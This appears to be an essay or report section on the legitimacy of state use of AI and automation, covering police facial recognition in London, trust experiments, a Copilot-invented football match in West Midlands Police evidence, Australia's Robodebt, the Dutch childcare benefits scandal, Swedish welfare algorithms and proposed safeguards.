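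The alternative to a chatbot is often an online form, rather than a human who replies at once, as Robin did. Police Chief Magazine's *The Impact of Online Crime Reporting on Community Trust* describes American websites that usually open with a warning that filing a false report is a crime. Victims then have to work through a complicated form with little or no help, may be locked out if they take too long, and rarely hear back. A chatbot that explained the form and told people what had happened to their report could be a real improvement, even if people would rather talk to an officer.

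Britain is also introducing software that decides whether callers reach the police. The non-emergency number, 101, receives about 20 million calls a year, and the Home Office thinks about 4 million of them are meant for other services, such as local councils. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes a system that redirects these callers without connecting them to a call handler. It also screens out nuisance calls, and in a pilot it stopped people who wanted to report a missing umbrella or ask the police for a lift. The system is expected to save up to £8.5 million a year.

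This gives the software more power than Bobbi has, because a caller may not reach a person unless the software classifies the problem as a police matter. In 32 interviews with senior decision-makers about digital contact, Helen Wells found that forces had already designed such services mainly around their own needs. If the new system wrongly redirected 1% of the 16 million calls that belong with the police, it would turn away 160,000 calls a year. Some of those callers would probably not try again.

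## Does police AI weaken public consent to policing?

British police forces have long claimed to work by consent, but it is hard to say what consent would mean for people who walk past a facial recognition camera. Unlike people who ring 101, they have not chosen to contact the police, and the police have no interest in most of them.

"Policing by consent" is the idea that the police draw their power from the public's general agreement rather than from the state's ability to use force. The idea goes back to instructions that London's first police officers received in 1829, and people usually credit it to Robert Peel, the home secretary who founded the force. The consent belongs to the public as a whole, so a burglar cannot escape arrest by withdrawing his own. This also makes it difficult to tell when the public has given or withdrawn its consent.

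Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, treat legitimacy as a continuing exchange, which they call dialogic. The police claim a right to some power, the public responds, the police may change their claim as a result, and the process repeats. On this account, a force that introduces a new technology is making a new claim, and the public's past consent does not settle whether that claim is legitimate.

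The police also have more than one audience. A shopkeeper who wants thieves caught and a young man whom officers often stop may respond very differently to the same camera. Compliance does not prove consent either. Bottoms and Tankebe distinguish people who accept that the police have a right to their power from people who go along with it because they have little power themselves, and a crowd that walks past a camera without protest could include both.

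Their account is mainly about perceived legitimacy. They borrow Raz's term "legitimate authority", but in their version authority becomes legitimate when people accept its claim, even if the claim is false.

In *The Anatomy of Police Legitimacy*, Martin and Bradford doubt that much of this exchange takes place in the street. An officer who stops and searches someone may cite the law, but if the person keeps objecting, the officer usually insists rather than arguing about the moral basis of police power. Police organisations make such arguments more often than individual officers. They also need approval from other powerful bodies before they can seek the public's. Facial recognition fits this account, because the argument about it has mostly been between police chiefs, campaigners, judges and ministers.

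### Who is scanned, who is listed and who was asked

Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* how live facial recognition works. A camera captures the faces of passers-by, and software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces on a police watchlist, and alerts officers if the similarity reaches a preset score. The officers then compare the two images and decide what to do. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's biometric data and blurs their face on the officers' screens.

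Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes the camera. Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police tested cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The cameras check people without the individual suspicion that a police officer normally needs before searching someone.

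For a short list and a quiet street, a defender of police facial recognition could reasonably compare the camera to an officer who holds some photographs and watches people pass. She also looks at everyone, and nobody thinks she needs their permission. The comparison is weaker for software that can check several faces a second against a long list, because the limits of officers' memory used to protect people from this kind of search.

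The watchlist raises a separate problem that greater accuracy would not solve. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules of the register. The software presumably identified the other 79 correctly, but police did not arrest them. One can defend these stops because restrictions on sex offenders mean little if nobody checks compliance. But that defence depends on who is on the list, and adding people with unpaid fines would require a different justification.

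The Met has used live facial recognition in ordinary operations since 2020, but the Home Office did not begin consulting the public on a specific law until December 2025. The department also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales and held discussions with under-represented groups, according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, complained in its response that the technology had spread through police forces without specific legislation.

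Bottoms and Tankebe would expect the police to make a claim before the public responds to it. But the public's response matters less if years of use and investment have made the claim hard to withdraw. A national survey also gives little weight to the places with the most cameras. If its sample matched the population, it would have included only about 25 people from Croydon.

### The police case and the errors

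The police's best argument is that the cameras find dangerous people. The Croydon arrests included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, and one led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if criminals can adopt new technology and the police can't, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports.

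The arrests police make using facial recognition also matter for consent, because victims of crime are part of the public and most people probably want the police to find a man wanted for rape. The cameras also seem to make few mistakes. In its own report for the year to September 2025, the Met counted 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. By comparison, about seven in ten stops and searches in England and Wales lead to no further action. Someone who dislikes being stopped for no reason might well prefer the cameras to being stopped on an officer's hunch.

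The arrests are good evidence that the system finds wanted people, though the police might have found some of them anyway. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of the cameras' effect, because the published figures compare Croydon only with itself a year earlier. Other policing or a wider fall in crime could have caused some or all of the drop.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, or the watchlist may have contained more Black faces, giving Black passers-by more chances of a false match. In the second case, a better algorithm would not remove the disparity, because the disparity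 would result from whom the police were looking for.

Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, support part of the police case. In 2023 it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the Met used, but more false matches for Black people when the system was set to accept weaker matches. It found much larger differences in a separate system that police use to search stored images after a crime. At one setting, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office says a replacement without bias will be available to forces from 2027.

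Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, was one of the people the cameras misidentified. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched him with his brother, who was on bail for allegedly attacking him. The officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but still made him prove who he was, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The police describe an officer's judgement as the safeguard against a false match, but in this case the officers' doubts did not spare Thompson from having to prove his innocence.

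### What the courts decided

British judges have considered the technology in two major cases. In *Bridges* (2020), a man from Cardiff challenged its use by South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal ruled against the force because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not ban the technology, and it rejected the claim that the force's use of it was disproportionate.

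Thompson brought the other case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Met had decided to review its policy in March 2024, shortly after his stop. They sued in May, and in September it published a new policy. It also agreed to pay Thompson a sum to settle his original claim. The two claimants then challenged the new policy, which allows live facial recognition for only three purposes:

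- to search crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be;
- to protect major events and important sites;
- to find a particular person whom intelligence places at a location.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo argued that the policy still let the police use the cameras in almost any busy part of London. The judges upheld the policy in April 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the ruling, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), crime data, intelligence and the force's experience determine what counts as a hotspot, and many busy places do not qualify. Senior officers authorise each use and must consider whether the cameras are proportionate and whether they might discourage lawful protest.

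The ruling answered the narrow question of whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges refused to admit a professor's analysis of how much of London the policy covered, because it did not help with the legal question. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, they also found that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination.

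Rowley was therefore right that the ruling made the Met's use lawful, but the judges expressly declined to decide whether it was a good idea. The case helps show that the Met's use meets one of Beetham's three conditions for legitimate power, conformity to rules, but it shows much less about the other two, shared beliefs and consent.

The dispute fits the dialogic account fairly well, because the Met narrowed its claim after objections. But the objection that had an effect came from people with lawyers and a campaign behind them, and most people the cameras scan have no comparable way to respond. Thompson called the technology "stop and search on steroids" after the ruling and said he would try to challenge it, according to LBC.

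### A law still on the way

Ministers have partly accepted the critics' case. In a December 2025 statement, the policing minister called facial recognition powerful and effective but acknowledged "legitimate concerns" (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025). On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a specific law. An independent watchdog would oversee the police and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code would set standards for every force.

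The law would also limit facial recognition to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. This may restrict very little, because in a city of about nine million people, a wanted person could be on almost any busy street. The effect would depend largely on whether officers needed evidence about a particular person or only a general record of crime in the area.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found important details missing. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces use facial recognition in different ways, so people's protection may depend on where they live.

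In mid-November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. It had already paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans, and the Met planned to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. So in late 2026 live facial recognition is lawful, but police still use it under general powers and their own policies.

That weakens the claim to democratic authorisation without destroying it. Voters elect the ministers who fund the cameras, and Parliament could stop their use. But Parliament has not yet had to vote on who may be on a watchlist or how many people the police may scan to find one suspect. If it passes a law after the cameras have become routine, its members will be deciding whether to take away a tool the police already rely on.

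### An algorithm or an officer

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether people trust a police decision less when it relies on an algorithm. They recruited 642 UK residents online in November 2020, when British police used AI less widely than they do now. Each participant read about either a sergeant who stopped and searched some men behaving suspiciously or an inspector who sent extra officers to a crime hotspot, which left fewer for other areas.

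The researchers randomly varied whether the officer relied on experience or on an algorithm, and whether the decision worked. A successful search found items that could be used in a crime, and a successful deployment cut crime by 16%. The table gives average ratings of the decision. On each scale, zero is the overall average, and a typical person's rating differs from it by about 0.8.

| Decision | Basis | Trust | Fairness |
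|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | Officer's experience | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Stop and search | Algorithm | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Extra officers in a hotspot | Officer's experience | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Extra officers in a hotspot | Algorithm | −0.41 | −0.12 |

The algorithm greatly reduced trust in the hotspot decision but barely changed trust in the search. The paper's abstract reports that people also thought decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them. But the overall difference was too small to be statistically significant, because the algorithm seemed slightly fairer for the search and less fair for the hotspot.

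Hobson and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to let a machine make stop and search decisions because they know about racial bias in them. The preference for a machine border agent in Saulnier and Sivasubramaniam's experiment could have a similar explanation. For the hotspot, people may have wanted a human to decide because the decision affected a whole neighbourhood. Live facial recognition combines both kinds of decision, since the police first choose an area and then stop individuals. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how people will respond to it.

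Participants trusted successful decisions more, whether the officer used experience or an algorithm, and success made a larger difference to trust than the officer's method did overall. This supports the police's argument from arrests, but participants also rated successful decisions as less biased, even though finding something on one person doesn't make the search of an innocent person any fairer. People who hear only about the arrests may therefore overestimate how fairly the police use the cameras.

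The officer took the final action in every version, so the study tested algorithmic advice more than decisions by a machine. The study also took place only months after the British government used an algorithm to set school exam results and then abandoned it amid public anger.

### Who uses the tool and whom it watches

People's views may depend less on the technology than on who controls it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The researchers varied three features at random:

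- the agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, the national police agency;
- the tool either predicted where crime would occur or looked for misconduct by officers;
- the agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or said nothing about this.

Every version also warned that such tools might make errors and invade privacy. On a five-point scale, people trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly 0.27 points more than the FBI, and they were somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and share their data with it. But support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, which was not clearly different from zero. Average support was slightly below the middle of the scale for both agencies.

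The preference for the sheriff came mainly from Republicans. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so people may have been responding to the sheriff's politics as much as to local control. British police forces are local too, but a Londoner's trust in the Metropolitan Police may be very different from a rural Republican's trust in a sheriff.

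Whether the tool watched the public or the police made no difference on average. Democrats were more supportive of both uses, but Republicans were relatively more favourable to predicting crime and Democrats to detecting misconduct. Black respondents gave relatively less support to crime prediction, but the researchers found no such difference in trust or in willingness to pay or share data. The evidence that Black Americans respond differently is therefore modest.

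An agency's admission that it was not ready had no detectable effect. The public might not penalise an agency for lacking the expertise that Calo and Citron demand, even when the agency admits it. This is worrying for anyone who relies on public opinion to restrain the police.

People can also accept police AI without trusting it. In Queensland, Pool and colleagues (2026) found that more people accepted police AI than trusted it. A person might accept a system because it seems useful, or because objecting seems pointless. Bottoms and Tankebe would count only genuine recognition of the police's right to exercise power as full consent, so a poll on whether people find a technology acceptable is likely to overstate such consent.

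### Does trust produce support, or support produce trust?

People who trust the police tend to support police use of new technology. Ben Bradford, Julia Yesberg and others found this for live facial recognition among Londoners in 2020. By itself, the correlation could mean that trust makes people favour the cameras, that the cameras make people trust the police, or that some people approve of strong policing in general.

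Experiments give better evidence that trust in the police leads to support for the technology they use. In the Merseyside study, for example, favourable news about the police increased support for online crime reporting. People probably use their trust in the police as a shortcut, since few can assess a face-matching algorithm but most have an opinion about the officers who will use it.

Police technology can also weaken trust in the police. The most direct evidence is an experiment, cited by Schiff and colleagues, in which people who began with high trust expressed less of it after researchers mentioned number-plate readers. But the experiment concerned a different device, and it measured a reaction to a survey question rather than years of experience.

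Hobson and colleagues found a possible effect in the other direction. People who read about an algorithm later supported police algorithms in general more than people who read about an officer's experience. The researchers conclude that exposure to successful use makes the technology more acceptable. But nearly all the difference came from people who had read about an officer relying on experience for a stop and search, who were unusually unsupportive of algorithms. Those who had read about an officer's hotspot decision were as supportive as those who had read about an algorithm, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

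Trust in the police and support for police AI probably increase each other, but the evidence that trust increases support is stronger. If people support facial recognition because they trust the police, favourable polls are not independent evidence that the police use it well. That support could also disappear quickly after a scandal unrelated to the technology.

None of these studies followed the same neighbourhood before and after cameras arrived, so they cannot show whether police AI has weakened consent overall. To find out, researchers would have to compare Croydon with similar areas over several years, measuring what people thought of the police and whether they still reported crimes and came forward as witnesses.

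### When the police's own account is false

Generative AI, which writes text and makes images, can also affect consent by putting false material into police evidence. The public can only judge a police claim if what the police say is true.

In autumn 2025, following advice from West Midlands Police, the local safety group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The police evidence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from an internet search. In January 2026 he admitted that it came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

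The software was only part of what went wrong. The police inspectorate found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, which officers could have done without AI. But Copilot gave them false information that suited their case, and nobody checked it. The wrong answer to MPs made the damage worse because it concerned how the police had reached their advice, not just one match.

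People outside the force could discover this error because football clubs keep records of their matches. A false statement about tension in a neighbourhood or the mood of a group of supporters would be much harder to disprove. The supporters had to accept the ban whether or not the evidence was true, and they could not know that software had invented some of it.

A 2026 case in Saline County, in the United States, involved a photograph altered with AI. An officer might use AI software only to sharpen a picture or remove a bystander, but it can also change details that nobody asked it to change. People usually assume that a police photograph shows what was in front of the camera. Unless the police keep the original and disclose the alteration, a defendant or a journalist may have no way to find out what the software changed.

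## What happens to authority when an automated system wrongs people?

The football supporters in Birmingham missed one match because of false police evidence. In Australia and the Netherlands, governments wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed benefits, and continued for years after their own lawyers raised doubts. Official inquiries have since established most of what happened.

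### How an average became a debt

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used these annual figures to look for overpayments. A royal commission later set out how it worked, in passages that Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces:

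1. A computer compared the employer's figure with the income that the person had reported, and picked out discrepancies.
2. The department told the person to go online and explain the difference, sometimes for a period five years earlier.
3. If she accepted the employer's figure, did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the computer divided that figure evenly among the fortnights.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the computer recorded a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.
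5. The department took the money from her benefit, her tax refund or her bank account, or sent debt collectors.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. An invented example shows what averaging does to someone like her. Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December. In January she starts a course and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting that she has no income. She can earn up to A$400 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar above that. The computer spreads her A$26,000 over the 26 fortnights of the financial year.

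| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None | A$200 |
| False overpayment | None | A$300 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayments add up to A$3,900, and the penalty brings the demand to A$4,290, although Mia owes nothing. The calculation would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, but few claimants had such steady pay. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, found that between 3% and 10% of claimants with earnings had a stable income over the year, depending on the benefit, and slightly fewer among young people.

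Before Robodebt, staff used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement, and they also asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to disprove the debt. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the department had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and that the automated system produced 20,000 a week.

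The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Carney puts the number of people at 526,000.

### Who knew about Robodebt

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, questioned the plan in late 2014 because the law required the government to count what people actually earned each fortnight. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan needed a change in the law. Within weeks, officials had rewritten the proposal, removing any mention of averaging and assuring the Cabinet that the way of assessing income would not change.

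The royal commission concluded that Morrison, who later became prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled officials at Social Services about the averaging. The report cleared Morrison of corruption and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

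Other warnings followed. Pilot results implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist that staff could not check the computer's results against evidence people had already sent in. Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, responded to public criticism partly by using benefit recipients' information in the media, which the royal commission called an abuse of power.

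Many people who appealed to a tribunal won, because the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, which kept them out of public view, and it continued to use averages for everyone else. Carney estimates that only one in 2,000 of the faulty decisions reached the tribunal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation by leaving out the 2014 legal advice and wrongly suggesting that the department had resolved its concerns.

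In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later refunded what it had collected. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and after the royal commission uncovered what officials had known, victims won a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million. The government had expected the scheme and related measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

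### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, in advance and based on their own estimates of income and costs. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The riskiest applications went to an official, who was not told why the model had picked them. A separate team investigated childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects, so the model played no part in how many families came under suspicion.

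The office then stopped the allowance and asked the parent for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. If it found even a small fault, it could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parent could prove that she had paid €11,500. She would owe the full €10,000 under this all-or-nothing rule, but only about €417 under a proportionate one. If the office also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused her an ordinary repayment plan.

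Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, described parents receiving letters that demanded €125,000 at short notice, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The government first estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents, but has since recognised around 40,000 as victims.

Officials had clear warnings here too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised her managers that they had wronged one agency's customers and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman criticised the office over the same case that summer. Members of parliament who asked questions received late, incomplete and wrong information, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported from the first parliamentary inquiry.

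Going to court did not help most parents. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing rule after its disastrous effects were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court changed its position in October 2019. A Dutch parent could lose even with a good lawyer and complete evidence of how the rule had ruined her, whereas an Australian who reached the tribunal had a good chance of winning.

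The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax office.

### Sweden, where outsiders could not look

In 2020, a program assigned children in Gothenburg to schools. It measured distances in a straight line, although a river runs through the city, and it sent some children to schools far from home. Sweden has had a law on public access to official documents since 1766, but the law did not give parents access to the program. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) says the local government refused to share the code and blocked a legal inquiry by arguing that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed it. It would have been very hard for them to prove this without seeing the code.

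Journalists had similar trouble with the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which used machine learning to choose benefit claims for fraud investigation. In October 2021 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the agency about its algorithms. The agency rejected nearly all of the dozens of requests that followed over the next three years, and the reporters went to court twice.

The reporters got the data they needed from another public body, an independent inspectorate, after the agency refused to release it. The inspectorate had used the data to study the model that scored claims from parents who stay at home with a sick child, and in 2018 it concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency disputed this. The reporters published their findings with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* in November 2024. The data protection authority intervened in June 2025, and the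 agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

Figures on how often the model wrongly flagged women or people born abroad would not help anyone cheat, so the risk of fraudsters gaming the model is a poor reason to withhold them. That risk is a reasonable objection, though, to publishing the model's factors and their weights.

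### A program that outlived its law

Australia had another failure in automated welfare after Robodebt. In 2022 parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before stopping their payments for missing appointments or failing to apply for work. The computer system went on cancelling payments automatically, cutting off 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

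In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework: when the law is changed but the system isn't*. This time, staff from the responsible department had told the Ombudsman about the suspected illegality themselves, in November 2024, and the department paused the cancellations. That was an improvement on 2017, but it came more than two years after the first people lost their income.

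### Was the machine to blame?

These cases involved much less AI than their reputation suggests.

| Case | AI | Fixed rules in software | Human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | Matching data, averaging income, issuing debts | Using averages unlawfully and making people disprove the debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A model that scored applications | Routine calculation and collection | Reclaiming a whole year's allowance and refusing repayment plans |
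| Gothenburg schools | None | Assigning places by distance | Choosing straight-line distance and withholding the code |
| Swedish parental benefit | A model that scored claims | None that mattered here | Investigating the people it flagged and refusing scrutiny |
| Australian job seekers | None | Cancelling payments | Leaving the system unchanged when the law changed |

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) blames the software. But the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel said in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that Robodebt involved no AI and only applied ordinary human decisions at scale. Carney thinks even calling the scheme automated decision-making is a stretch, because the department mostly took an existing process and removed the people from it.

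The history of Robodebt supports those who blame officials. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", senior staff knew that he wanted savings, and averaging claimants' incomes produced them. If the software had been the main problem, the department would presumably have fixed it once the fault was known, but the fault was public knowledge by early 2017 and the scheme ran for almost three more years. A more sophisticated model would not have helped, since the government already held data showing that claimants' incomes varied.

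But software was more than an excuse. Automation made it practical to apply an unlawful policy to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed most of the occasions on which an employee could have stopped it. At 20,000 debts a year, staff would have needed about 40 years to raise the 794,000 debts that Carney counts, and they might have rung an employer and discovered that a debt was false. Robodebt also did not follow the predicted course of "failure by success", because the averages were wrong from the start.

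It is harder to say that Dutch officials simply got the result they wanted. Politicians from several parties had called for a hard line on fraud, parliament had passed the law, and judges had approved the harshest reading of it. The risk model affected which families came under suspicion, and its use of nationality was discriminatory. But the ruinous sums came from the all-or-nothing rule, so a fairer model would still have ruined families, though a different mix of them. In the Australian job seekers' case, nobody seems to have wanted the unlawful cancellations, and neglect explains them better than malice or a bad algorithm.

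### Whether people had to pay

When Mia received her demand for A$4,290, no court had yet ruled against the scheme. It was prudent for her to respond, since the department could take the money from her bank account. Whether she also had a duty to pay depends on what kind of mistake the department made.

An authority can make a mistake while using a power it has. HMRC was wrong to think that Maria had left Britain, but the law allowed it to check her eligibility and to suspend payment while it checked. A tribunal that misjudges evidence makes the same kind of mistake. On Raz's theory, people can have a duty to follow even mistaken decisions of this kind.

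A public body can also act outside its powers, as the Australian government did. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averages. If public offices get their authority from democratic laws, as Christiano holds, a department has no authority to make a demand that contradicts those laws, so Mia had no duty to pay. Raz's test supports the same conclusion for most claimants, because their payslips were a far better guide to what they owed than the department's average.

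The best objection is that Mia could not have known this. Legal systems usually expect people to treat an official decision as valid until a court or tribunal sets it aside. Otherwise anyone who disliked a tax bill could declare it unlawful, and most of them would be wrong. This gives Mia a good reason to appeal before she ignores the demand, but a weaker reason to pay while she waits, and it holds only if appeals work. Tribunal rulings against averaging had no effect on other people's cases, and officials were hiding the advice that would have helped her. A government cannot fairly expect people to presume it acts lawfully while it hides its reasons for doubting that it does.

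Mia may still have had a duty to answer the department's first letter. A benefit system cannot work without information from claimants, and if the department had the legal power to ask for payslips, she should have sent what she could find. But her failure to reply would not have been evidence that she owed anything.

Some people who received unlawful demands did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a category for those whose debts, once the government had recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the sum it had already taken. Their duty to repay their real overpayments came from the benefit rules and would have existed without the demand. Himma makes the same point about correct directives in general.

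Until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court held that the law required parents to repay the full benefit. If courts settle what the law is, many of the tax office's demands were within its powers when parents received them, so any argument that those parents had no duty to pay has to rest on the demands being unjust. Rawls thought that citizens of a reasonably just state should normally obey even unjust laws, as long as the injustice stays within certain limits, but he doubted that this duty binds minorities who have suffered injustice for many years. A demand for €10,000 over a €500 gap in paperwork plausibly exceeds those limits, and families with a migration background received far more than their share of such demands. So a parent who used the money for rent instead of repaying it may have broken the law without doing anything morally wrong.

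### Apologies, money and trust

There is little direct evidence on whether victims came to trust the state again. No published study seems to have measured the same people's trust before and after they received an apology or a payment.

Morrison apologised in June 2020 for any hurt or harm the scheme had caused, but in 2023 he rejected the royal commission's criticisms of his part in it. Such an apology gives victims little reason to think the same people would act differently next time. The Council of State's apology to Dutch parents in 2021 was more convincing because the court had already changed the case law that had harmed them.

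Compensation has been slow. Australians who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,000 or A$1,750, about seven years after the scheme ended. Those who want the administrators to assess their individual losses must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The money also cannot undo the worst harm. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

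By March 2026, only 467 of the about 116,000 people who had registered for the settlement had objected to it. This suggests that most claimants found the terms acceptable, or at least not worth fighting, but it is a poor measure of trust, because people can accept money from a government and still dread hearing from it.

The effect on the wider public is also uncertain. Carney cites the Australian scholar Valerie Braithwaite's argument that governments threaten democracy when they lose their integrity in this way, but this argument does not measure the effect of such scandals. Dutch people's trust in their government fell sharply after 2020, but the pandemic and several other crises happened in the same period. Two months after the cabinet resigned over the scandal, the prime minister's party won the general election. Many voters either did not blame him or cared more about other issues.

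Nobody has gone to prison in either country. The Australian government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported that she called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing". The anti-corruption commission had found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, and it thought prosecutors should have considered charges if the admissible evidence had been strong enough. But its case depended on what the two had told its investigators, and Australian law bars prosecutors from using those statements against them.

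## Which safeguards can make the state's use of AI legitimate?

Safeguards can exist and still fail. Australia and the Netherlands had courts, ombudsmen and parliaments while their governments were sending out wrongful demands. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that regulators should make legitimacy an aim in its own right. He separates it from alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the right goals and behave safely. Even a perfectly aligned system could face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not accept anyone's right to set its goals. Similarly, social media let far more people publish and organise, but the public still asked why a few companies should make the rules for speech.

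Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and he proposes three principles for securing it:

- Integration: the rules for a system come from a body that people already accept as a maker of rules, such as a legislature or an agency following its usual public procedure.
- Familiarity: officials explain the rules and their reasons in forms that people in that country already know, such as a plain-language rulebook or a reasoned decision letter.
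- Contestation: people can get an impartial second look within a published time, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

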